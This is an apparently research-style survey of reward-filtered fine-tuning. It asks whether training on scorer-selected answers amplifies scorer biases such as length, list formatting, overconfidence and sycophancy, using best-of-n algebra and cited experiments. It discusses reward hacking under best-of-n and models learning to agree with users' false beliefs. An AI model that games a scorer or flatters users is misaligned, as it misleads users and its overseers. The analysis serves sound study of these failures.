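# Does Fine-Tuning on Reward-Filtered Data Amplify the Scorer's Biases Beyond the Data?

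## Reward-filtered fine-tuning and what amplification means

Reward-filtered fine-tuning, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains a language model on answers that an automatic scorer has rated highly. A developer collects many answers to each prompt in a large set, scores them all, and trains the model on the best ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the method as among the most widely used and least documented in its field. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert lists WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the projects that used it.

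Some scorers reward length, others flattery or a confident tone, so the answers that pass the filter tend to show more of these features than the answers that went into it. A model fine-tuned on the filtered answers may then show these features less than, as much as or more than those answers do. Much of the published work on "amplification" does not distinguish how the filter changes the data from how the model compares with that data.

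### From examples to a filter

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the answers in a dataset of prompts and answers more probable. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, writes the quantity to maximize as the sum of log π(y | x) over the dataset, where x is a prompt, y its answer and π the model. Developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to respond to prompts rather than write them.

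The scorer is often a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people or other models have compared, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that a judge picks answer A over answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. The scorer can also be a general-purpose language model with grading instructions (an LLM judge) or a program that checks a sum or runs tests on code.

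*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter with unusual precision. Its scorer uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and an answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the maximum possible total. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw n answers to the prompt. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more, with enough randomness in the sampling that the candidates differ.
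2. Score every answer.
3. Keep the answer with the highest score, provided it exceeds a fixed threshold. If no answer does, discard the prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model on the surviving pairs of prompt and answer, with the ordinary supervised objective.

Without the threshold, steps 1 to 3 are best-of-n sampling, which developers also use without fine-tuning to pick the answer a user sees. Li and colleagues drew their candidates from several models, whereas Lambert describes drawing them from the model being trained. Lambert also describes keeping the highest-scoring pairs across the whole set instead of one per prompt, which can overrepresent easy prompts.

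The method does improve models. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on filtered answers raised a 14-billion-parameter base model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 22.8 to 44.4. Reinforcement learning on rubric scores then raised it to 69.3.

Unlike filtering, reinforcement learning uses the scorer throughout training. The model keeps writing new answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the original. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a reinforcement learning loop.

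Reward-filtered fine-tuning does not use the scores after step 3. They are not part of the training objective, so an answer that barely cleared the threshold counts the same as one that cleared it easily. The scorer's quirks can affect the model only through the text of the kept answers and the choice of prompts. It is therefore natural to expect the model to show these quirks about as strongly as its data does, and a stronger effect would need an explanation.

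### Scorer bias

A scorer is biased toward a feature if that feature raises an answer's score without making the answer better. Not every scoring error is a bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error about the content, whereas a judge that ranks a false claim above a true one because the false one cites an impressive-sounding reference work has a bias. Changing the irrelevant feature shifts a biased judge's verdict in a predictable direction, even when the answer's quality stays the same. The paper's benchmark covers 12 such features, including length, confident tone, emotional tone and the order in which the answers appear.

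*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measures bias by using a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions of each differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. The feature counts as a bias if the versions with it get a higher reward on average, but a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks them less than half the time.

The definition depends on the judge being reliable. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges picked the more sycophantic of two answers roughly 75–85% of the time, while people did so about 50% of the time. A judge like that would fail to catch flattery. Wang and colleagues also check their final candidates by hand.

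Recent surveys leave little doubt that current scorers have such biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the field. The clearest result was for overconfidence. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at scoring it above an incorrect one by 22.6% on average. The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model otherwise got right, and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

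The direction of length bias varies between reward models. The oldest of the five gave higher scores to verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalized long answers and even scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Anyone studying a particular pipeline can therefore no longer assume that the scorer favors length, and has to measure the direction of the bias first.

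Wang and colleagues found a stranger bias in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, when they tested it on prompts asking for the assistant's political opinions. In one batch, answers with triple spaces between words scored 0.41 higher on average than the same answers with normal spacing, but the spaced version had a win rate of 3% with the judge. The model also gave higher scores to invented details about events that never happened. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains reward models' scores in plain language, found higher scores for explanations in ordered steps.

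A bias can also appear on some prompts but not others. Skywork-V2-8B strongly rewarded lists when users asked for how-to guides, but not on a broad mixture of prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) found that reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of its prompts in which the user states a false belief, and a lower one on the rest.

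Much of this comes from the comparisons used to train the reward model. A label records which answer someone preferred but not why, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering*, so the reward model can learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers. Reducing one bias may also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to a reinforcement learning run. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. None of the 30 published mitigation works they reviewed reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

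### Base rate, data rate and model rate

Suppose a scorer is biased toward bulleted lists, and a program counts the answers that contain one. Separating the effect of selection from the effect of training requires three measurements. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measurement | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Lists in the original model's answers | 20% |
| Data rate | Lists in the filtered training answers | 28% |
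| Model rate | Lists in the fine-tuned model's answers | 35% |

The rise from 20% to 28% is the selection effect. The filter causes it before any training, so a developer could measure it without training a model on the data. The rise from 28% to 35% is amplification beyond the data, because the model writes lists more often than the examples it learned from. Someone who compares only the original and final models sees a 15-point rise and cannot tell that the filter accounts for 8 of those points. If the final model had been at 25%, the same person would still see a 5-point rise, even though the model wrote lists less often than its training examples.

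All of this assumes comparable prompts, but the filter can change the mix of prompts. Say half the prompts are how-to questions, where the original model uses lists 30% of the time, and half are other questions, where it does so 10% of the time. The base rate is 20%. If the threshold removes half of the other questions, how-to questions make up two thirds of what is left, and the original model's rate on the remaining prompts is already about 23%. Roughly 3 points of apparent selection effect would then come from the mix of prompts rather than the choice between answers. Conversely, a test set made up only of how-to questions would show a high model rate even if the model had copied its data exactly. When candidates come from several models, as in *RubricHub*, the data rate also depends on how often the other models use lists.

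Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose answers with list-like structure more often than human annotators did, but most of that gap probably comes from comparing different pairs. In the human comparisons they examined where only one of the two answers had list-like structure, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but they were tested on pairs of rewrites that differed mainly in structure. On those pairs, they disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time.

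If the 28% and the 35% each come from 1,000 independent answers, the standard error of their difference is about 2 points. A 7-point gap is then hard to attribute to chance, but a 2-point gap could easily be noise. The model rate also depends on how one draws answers from the finished model, and a developer who repeats the cycle starts the next round from a higher base rate.

### What published reports of amplification measure

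Few papers that use the word "amplification" report all three rates. Shapira and colleagues use it for the difference between the original model's answers and the best-of-n pick, which is a selection effect. They also use it for the difference between the original model and the model after reinforcement learning, which is a total effect.

Hahm and colleagues similarly prepared a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Picking the best of 16 answers raised the share containing the keyword from 0.20 to 0.60 without further training. Reinforcement learning and DPO raised the share from 0.19 to 1.00. That increase is striking, but it measures the total change from before training to after.

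*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) defines amplification by the total change in a behavior. A procedure amplifies the behavior if its rate afterwards exceeds the starting rate by more than a set margin. One of the paper's experiments is reward-filtered fine-tuning in the strict sense, with an outside reward model choosing among the model's own answers. The starting models had already learned to confirm users' wrong arithmetic. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, by 1.5 points on average. In a control that trained on the model's own answers without any selection, it fell by 0.7 points. This suggests that selection matters, though the control also drew its answers in a different way. The results don't show whether the models became more sycophantic than the data they were trained on. The selected answers could have been 1.5 points more sycophantic than the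 starting model, with training reproducing the full increase, or 5 points more sycophantic, with the trained model falling 3.5 points short of them.

The usage is still not wrong, because someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the total. The split matters to someone who wants to predict or reduce that total. If models stay at or below their data rate, a developer can count lists, flattery and hedges in the filtered set before training and know roughly the highest rates to expect. If models exceed their data rate, those counts will be too low and will falsely reassure the developer.

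The main question is whether a fine-tuned model shows a scorer's bias more often than its training answers do, on comparable prompts. A related question is whether reinforcement learning against the same scorer increases the bias more. In reinforcement learning, the scorer keeps changing the model's answers and no fixed dataset sets a ceiling, so the comparison has to use the total increase in bias under each method. The last question is whether the model also picks up biases that the training examples did not contain. For example, a model trained on answers that reflect a scorer's bias toward lists might also begin to flatter if the scorer rewards flattery too. Researchers can test for this by deliberately keeping one bias out of the training examples (a held-out bias) and checking whether it appears anyway.

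## How selecting top-scored samples concentrates a scorer's bias

The size of the selection effect depends on the feature's base rate, the number of answers the developer draws per prompt, and how often the scorer ranks an answer with the feature first. For a yes-or-no feature such as "contains a list", the effect can be calculated with simple algebra.

### Two answers per prompt

Suppose a developer draws two answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the higher score. Let p be the base rate, the probability that any one answer contains a list. For each prompt, either both answers contain a list, only one does, or neither does.

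- Both answers contain a list, with probability p². The kept answer has a list whatever the scores are.
- Exactly one answer contains a list, with probability 2p(1−p). Let q be the probability that the scorer picks that one.
- Neither answer contains a list, with probability (1−p)², so the kept answer has none.

Adding up the cases in which the kept answer has a list gives

data rate = p² + 2p(1−p)q.

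With p = 0.2 and q = 0.75, this is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28, which matches the 28% in the invented example above. With q = 0.5 it is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, so the filter doesn't change the rate. Subtracting p from the data rate gives the selection effect, p(1−p)(2q−1). At q = 0.75, the filter adds 12.5 points to a feature with a base rate of 50%. It adds only about 1 point to a feature with a base rate of 2%, but that still increases the feature's rate by about half.

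The value of q can differ from prompt to prompt, and an average can hide this. Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts by whether a reward model favored agreeing with the user's false belief or correcting it, using answers from a different model. When they then ran best-of-n, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the others. If q is 0.75 on 35% of prompts and 0.25 on the rest, with p = 0.2 throughout, the overall rate falls from 20% to 17.6%. A developer who checks only the overall rate will miss the rise to 28% on the 35% of prompts where q is 0.75.

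### Larger pools

The answer kept from n candidates can contain a list only if at least one candidate does. The share of kept answers with a list therefore has a ceiling of 1 − (1−p)^n, where p is the chance that a single candidate contains one. At p = 0.2, the ceiling is 59% for n = 4 and 97% for n = 16. The ceiling also keeps very rare flaws rare in the data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that best-of-n returns only answers that the original model produced, so finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws. A flaw that appears in one answer out of 10,000 can reach at most 0.16% of the data at n = 16.

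A scorer reaches the ceiling only if it ranks every answer with a list above every answer without one. In a milder case, the scorer picks at random, but each answer with a list is three times as likely to be picked as each answer without one. The answer with a list then wins a mixed pair three times out of four, so q is 0.75 as before.

| Answers drawn (n) | Data rate in the raffle | Ceiling | KL bound |
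|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 36% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 41% | 97% | 1.84 |

In the raffle, the data rate never passes 43%, however many answers the developer draws. With a different scorer that has the same q, it could be much higher. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the curve for lists is centered on a somewhat higher score, almost all of the very highest scores belong to lists and the data rate approaches 100% as n grows. How a scorer treats pairs is therefore not enough to predict its effect on a pool of 16.

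Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the selection effect at any n. It is n times the covariance, across the original model's answers, between having the feature and U^(n−1). Here U is an answer's quantile, the share of the original model's answers to the prompt that score no higher. For n = 2, this reduces to the formula above when there are no tied scores. For larger n, answers below the top of the ranking have almost no weight. At n = 16, an answer at the 80th percentile gets a weight of 0.8^15, or about 0.04, while one at the 99th percentile gets 0.86. Selection could therefore make lists more common in the data even if the scorer rates them slightly lower on average, provided that a few lists get the highest scores.

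In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derived the distribution of best-of-n answers and showed that it depends only on how the scores rank the candidates, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect. The effect of a 0.41-point bonus, like the one Wang and colleagues found for triple spaces, therefore depends on how close the candidates' scores would otherwise be. The bonus matters a lot when they would be within a few tenths of a point of each other, and hardly at all when they would be several points apart.

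The last column of the table concerns the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model, which many papers put at log n − (n−1)/n, using natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers and one scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, the value it would have if best-of-n always returned the higher-scoring answer. The formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include the same one twice, which is usually true of long free-form answers but often not of short factual ones.

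Even where the formula is accurate, it is a poor guide to bias because its only variable is n. A scorer that ranked long answers by a meaningless property of their text would move the distribution about as far as an excellent scorer. Wahi makes a similar point about KL divergence in general, which can be small when the distribution moves toward a scorer's defect and large when it moves in directions where the scorer is accurate.

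### An experiment with bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured the selection effect with scorers whose biases they had partly created. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a public set of answer pairs, then trained one reward model on the rest. They trained three others on the same data plus a small number of added pairs, in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list.

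A very small share of planted pairs was enough to create a bias. On 200 test pairs that differed only in whether the answer used a list, the reward model trained on the cleaned data picked the list 51.0% of the time. Adding planted list pairs as 0.35% of the data raised that to 74.0%, close to the value of q in the worked example. The model trained with both kinds of planted pairs (0.70% bold and 1.40% list) picked bold text 83.0% of the time and lists 80.0% of the time.

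Zhang and colleagues then had Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model from Meta, write n answers to each of 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark and about 2,000 from another set. For each prompt, they kept the answer that each reward model scored highest. The shares of kept answers with bold text and with lists rose with n under all four reward models. Under the reward model with both planted biases, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. No model was trained on the kept answers, so the experiment isolates the effect of selection.

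The increases are smaller than the two-answer formula predicts. With p = 0.571 and q = 0.80, lists should already make up 72% of the kept answers at n = 2. The gap probably has two causes. First, the 80% comes from pairs with identical content, whereas real candidates also differ in accuracy, length and other ways that often affect the score more than formatting does. Second, the formula assumes the same base rate on every prompt. If the model nearly always uses a list for some prompts and nearly never for others, most candidates for a given prompt have the same format, and the scorer's preference for lists has little effect. A developer should therefore not put a bias measured on carefully matched pairs straight into the formula. Counting the lists among the kept answers is easy and gives the data rate directly.

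### When the scorer does not prefer the feature

The reward model trained on the cleaned data showed almost no preference between an answer with a list and the same answer without one, since 51.0% of 200 pairs is indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet the share of answers with lists still rose with n when this model's scores were used to select samples. One plausible explanation is that answers with lists tended to have something else that the model rewarded.

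Selecting top-scored answers can make a feature more common even when the scorer is perfect. Suppose half of a model's answers are complete, and that 30% of the complete answers contain a list but only 10% of the incomplete ones do, so 20% of all answers contain one. The scorer always ranks complete answers above incomplete ones, and formatting has no effect on its scores. If we keep the best of two draws, 75% of the kept answers are complete and 25% contain a list. With four draws, 29% contain a list, and with more draws the figure levels off at 30%, the rate among complete answers. Given two unedited answers, one with a list and one without, this scorer picks the one with the list 66% of the time, even though adding a list to an answer and changing nothing else would not affect its score. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built a similar link between quality and a keyword into their experiment.

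*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for telling the two situations apart. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without an attribute also measures the effect of anything else that differs between them. If negative reviews contain more typos than positive ones, for example, a comparison by sentiment partly measures the effect of typos. Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each answer to reverse the attribute, then rewrite the result to restore it, and they compare the scores of the two rewrites. Because both versions are rewrites, side effects such as corrected typos tend to cancel out.

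Rewriting is the right test of whether a scorer has a bias, but the cruder comparison is more useful for predicting what the filter will do, because the filter chooses among whole, unedited answers. The covariance in Shapira and colleagues' formula also doesn't distinguish between a feature that raises the score and one that merely accompanies a high score. A rise from base rate to data rate therefore doesn't prove that the scorer is biased, though the model trains on the same number of extra lists either way.

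A feature can be so closely tied to quality that the two are hard to separate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging quality, the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. A filter that chose accurately between such outputs would keep almost only the longer ones. The researchers generated new versions in which the normally shorter output was longer, but they caution that this still does not isolate length, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and regenerating an answer to hit a word count may change its quality in other ways.

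### Why true quality can rise and then fall

Developers draw large pools of candidates because the answers they keep are then usually better. Past a certain pool size n, however, the kept answers can get worse while their scores keep rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item's value the most. An answer can get the top score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the scorer greatly overrates.

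The effect of drawing more answers depends on how true quality changes near the top of the scorer's ranking. The kept answer lies on average at the 67th percentile for n = 2, the 80th for n = 4 and the 94th for n = 16. If true quality improves all the way up the ranking, drawing more answers always helps. If it improves through most of the ranking but drops near the top, drawing more answers can help at first and then do harm, a pattern Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking. Quality can also fall and then recover, or fall from the start.

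Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the expected quality of the kept answer either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is too broad as stated because it allows true quality to vary in any bounded way along the ranking. For example, if true quality at percentile u (written as a fraction) is u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³, the expected quality of the kept answer peaks at about n = 2, falls until about n = 10 and then rises again. The theorem holds when true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, which covers the four patterns above.

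One of their experiments shows that a scorer can do harm even when it is flawed on only a small share of answers. They generated 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt with a small language model, and treated a reward model's scores as the truth. They then made a second scorer that agreed with the truth except among its own top answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. As n increased, the true quality of the answer chosen by best-of-n rose and then fell. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of answers, a gentler selection rule achieved about 10% higher true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. The harm appears at larger n because the chance that best-of-n returns an answer from the top 5% grows from 19% at n = 4 to 56% at n = 16 and 92% at n = 50.

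The flaw in that experiment was artificial, but the pattern also appeared with ordinary reward models. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the training labels wrong. In some runs, quality rose and then fell. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with the large model's from the start, so the best policy was not to select at all. The larger model was the measure of true quality, so this test would miss any bias that both models shared.

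The paper's abstract describes the rise and fall as inevitable for methods like best-of-n, which is a stronger claim than its theorem supports. In Wahi's counterexample, a scorer adds the same constant to every answer's true quality. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so the scorer does no harm at any n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), which analyzes the problem using extreme value statistics, also reports reward hacking on some datasets but not others.

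Quality and bias can also change direction at different values of n. In the experiment with bold text and lists, the share of formatted answers rose as the pool grew, and the formulas allow that rise to start before quality peaks. A developer who picks the n that tests best for overall quality can still end up with data that contains far more lists than the original model's answers.

One way to limit the problem is to avoid always selecting the top-scored answer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a rule that approximates drawing at random from the answers above a score threshold. Beyond a certain pool size, adding more answers no longer moves the selection further up the ranking. This limits how concentrated a bias can become but does not remove it, because the answers above the threshold may already contain more lists than the rest.

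### Choosing among answers matched on the feature

A more direct remedy is to compare only answers that are alike in the feature. For example, a researcher can draw 16 answers and check whether the first contains a list. If it does, they keep the highest-scoring answer with a list. If it doesn't, they keep the highest-scoring answer without one. The first answer is an ordinary draw from the original model, so on every prompt the probability of keeping an answer with a list equals the base rate, and the selection effect for that feature is zero no matter how much the scorer rewards lists.

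The matched rule chooses from a smaller pool, which lowers the average score of the answers it keeps. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow the same normal distribution for answers with and without lists, and p is 0.2. Plain best-of-16 then keeps an answer that is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The matched rule achieves 1.52, slightly less than plain best-of-10. The loss is modest because the expected maximum grows slowly with the size of the pool. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies a more pessimistic way of selecting answers, gives the standard bound on this maximum, √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean for N draws.

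The loss is uneven, however. When the rule requires a list, there are 4 candidates on average, compared with 13 when it requires an answer without one. The kept lists average 0.96 standard deviations above the mean, and the other kept answers average 1.66. If the base rate is 2%, the pool of lists contains 1.3 answers on average, so there is almost no selection among them and the model would learn the rare feature mostly from mediocre examples.

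Matching can also discard real improvements. The loss is small in the example with complete and incomplete answers, because the pool contains plenty of complete answers without lists. It would be severe with outputs like those in *JudgmentBench*, because a rule limited to answers of equal length would rarely have a better and a worse one to compare. If lists help readers of how-to guides, holding them at the base rate prevents the model from learning to use them more.

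The rule controls only what the developer thought to match. A scorer can still give the highest score to the answer with the most bullets among those that have a list, or to the one with the most bold text. Zhang and colleagues give an example of this risk in a reward model that its developers had trained further to remove several biases, not including formatting. Its preference for bold text fell, but the rate at which it picked lists on matched pairs rose from 68.5% to 84%.

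Related methods already control for length. *SERL* (2025), in which a model judges its own answers, counts a comparison only if the two answers are similar enough in length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) controls length when choosing pairs for preference training. Without that control, the trained models became excessively verbose and had lower length-adjusted win rates. This is evidence that such rules can help, although it comes from training on pairs, not on single filtered answers.

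Deleting every example that contains the feature has much bigger drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs with bold text or lists from a reward model's training data, which eliminated 57% of the pairs. The resulting model had almost no bias for or against either format, but its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

A developer can also keep the whole pool and subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that has the feature. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its base rate in KL-regularized reinforcement learning. When filtering, a developer could adjust the penalty until the feature's rate in the selected data matches its base rate. A single penalty would hold the rate only on average, so lists could still become more common on some prompts and rarer on others. Both the penalty and the matched rule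 need a reliable detector. A program can easily count lists, but flattery and agreement are much harder to detect because an answer can convey them through framing alone.

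## Why a fine-tuned model may match, undershoot or exceed its data

If lists appear in 28% of the filtered answers, the standard training objective favors a model that writes lists 28% of the time. This argument depends on several conditions, and real pipelines break most of them. Some of these violations reduce how often the model writes lists, and others increase it.

### The argument for an exact match

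Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log π(y | x) over the training answers. Let d(y | x) be the probability that the filter ends up keeping answer y for prompt x. With unlimited data, the average loss on a prompt splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of d + KL(d ‖ π).

Training cannot change the entropy of d. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π gives each answer the same probability as d does. The best possible model therefore matches d and produces answers with a list at the same rate as the data.

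The argument assumes that:

- training minimizes cross-entropy on the kept answers and nothing else;
- the model is flexible enough to fit them, and training runs until it does;
- there are enough examples for the pattern to carry over to new prompts, since the model usually sees only one kept answer per prompt;
- the developer samples from the finished model at temperature 1, which means using its learned probabilities unchanged;
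- the test prompts come from the same mix as the training prompts.

A model can match the rate of lists in its data without fitting the data perfectly, provided that training has found one particular adjustment. Suppose a model writes lists 35% of the time after training on data with 28%. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every answer with a list by e^τ, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. At τ = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to τ is exactly the model rate minus the data rate, here 0.07. Making lists slightly less likely therefore lowers the loss, and this remains true until the two rates agree.

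Finding it lowers the loss only slightly, however. If all prompts are alike, correcting 35% to 28% lowers the loss by about 0.011 nats per answer (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). At 0.5 nats per token, a 300-token answer has a loss of 150 nats, so the correction reduces it by less than 0.01%. Training could plausibly stop with an error of this size remaining.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument. They sort answers into classes by any rule and ask whether the model is calibrated, for example whether the answer it gives 70% of the time is correct on 70% of such questions. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment to the class probabilities, within a certain family, would improve it. They also claim, with partial proofs and experiments, that cross-entropy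 training finds these adjustments when the model can predict the class of its answer before it starts writing.

More than 650 evaluations fit that claim. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, whatever their size. Those that reasoned step by step before answering math questions were not, presumably because they could not predict what answer the reasoning would reach. In a comparison of three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO. These results support the exact-match argument only indirectly, because the experiments compared the models with correct answers, not with the style of their fine-tuning data. If the theory extends to style, it should work best for features that a model can determine early, such as an opening compliment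 or a list, and less well for an error late in a long calculation.

A model can also match its data on average but not on particular prompts. Suppose half the questions in the filtered data are how-to questions, and lists appear in 50% of the answers to those and 6% of the answers to the rest. A model that only partly separates the two kinds of question might write lists in 40% and 16% of its answers, respectively. The overall rate is 28% for both the data and the model, but the rate on the other questions has more than doubled.

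### Unfinished training

Fine-tuning starts from the original model, so the rate of lists starts at 20%. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of a list. Each small training step raises that number in proportion to the remaining gap between the model's rate and the data's 28%, so the model's rate climbs more slowly as it approaches 28%. Stopping halfway in log-odds gives a rate of about 24%.

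Few passes through the data, a low learning rate or a penalty for moving away from the original weights can all make a model undershoot its data, so a brief fine-tuning run is likely to undershoot. A model trained for so long that it memorizes the kept answers will, almost by definition, match the data rate on the training prompts. On new prompts, however, it may become overconfident and give 95% probability to a choice that should get 70%, which resembles the effect of sampling at a low temperature.

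### Sampling temperature

Developers often sample below temperature 1 because this makes answers more coherent, though less varied. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula, which raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then divides by the sum of the results. If there are only two options, such as opening with a list or with prose, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, a 60% chance of a list becomes 69%, because the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25.

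| Learned rate | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| 60% | 64% | 69% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

A low temperature thus makes the majority option more frequent and the minority option less frequent. At T = 0.5, even a model that has learned the data rate perfectly will exceed it if the rate is 60% and fall well short of it if the rate is 28%.

The effect of T depends on the rate for each prompt, not the overall rate. If lists appear in 70% of the answers to 40% of the prompts and in none of the answers to the rest, the overall rate is again 28%. At T = 0.5, the 70% becomes 84% and the overall rate rises to 34%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have predicted a fall to 13%.

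The calculation is exact for a single choice between two options, but only a rough guide for whole answers. If an answer has five points where a list could begin, each with a 20% chance, about 67% of answers contain a list. At T = 0.5, each 20% falls to 6%, and the share of answers with a list drops to 26%. The share drops because starting a list was the less likely option at each point, even though most answers contained one.

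Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, also prove that sampling token by token at a low temperature differs from sharpening the distribution over complete answers, which raises each answer's whole probability to the power 1/T. Suppose a model opens with a list 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way, and opens with prose 60% of the time and then picks among three equally likely continuations. Token-by-token sampling at T = 0.5 lowers the share of lists to 31%. Sharpening whole answers raises it to 57%, because the list answer is the most probable single answer. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that exact sampling from the sharpened whole-answer distribution is intractable, so the token-by-token effect is the one that matters in practice.

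Temperature can also act twice. If a model writes lists 60% of the time at T = 1 and the developer draws the candidates at T = 0.5, 69% of them contain a list before any filtering. A model that learns this rate and then runs at T = 0.5 writes lists 84% of the time. The scorer did not cause this increase. To separate it from the effects of filtering and fitting, a developer has to measure the original and fine-tuned models at the same temperature, ideally at T = 1 as well as at the setting users will get.

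### Weak features in classifiers

Learning methods also have an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some patterns over others that fit the data about as well. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) studies this in classifiers, which assign each example to a category. It defines amplification as the share of examples a classifier puts in a category minus the category's true share, which is close to a model rate minus a data rate.

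One of their two mechanisms can operate without any flaw in the learner. When the inputs are weak predictors of the right category, the most accurate policy is to predict the more common one. With a 75% majority and category averages only half a standard deviation apart, the best possible classifier chooses the majority almost every time. This carries over poorly to text generators, because a classifier outputs its most likely category, which amounts to sampling at a temperature near 0. A language model that cannot predict which prompts call for lists minimizes its cross-entropy by giving lists their average rate in the training data, and sampling at temperature 1 reproduces that rate.

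The other mechanism involves weak features, which are only slightly informative inputs. Leino and colleagues generated data with two equally common categories. Each category had one strong feature, and many weak features all pointed toward one of them. Before training converged, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a model step by step) gave the weak features too much weight. An example from the other category will have some of these weak features by chance. Because they all point the same way, their excess weights add up, and the model can misclassify the example. With 1,000 weak features, the classifier chose the favored category 24 points too often. The overweighting shrank as training data increased.

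A smaller effect appeared in a deep network trained to predict whether a photographed face had the label "attractive". Its predicted label frequencies were off by 7.7 points, although the two labels were almost equally common in the data. Removing the influence of weak features from the last layer reduced this error to 0.2 points and raised accuracy slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%, so the amplification had not made the network more accurate.

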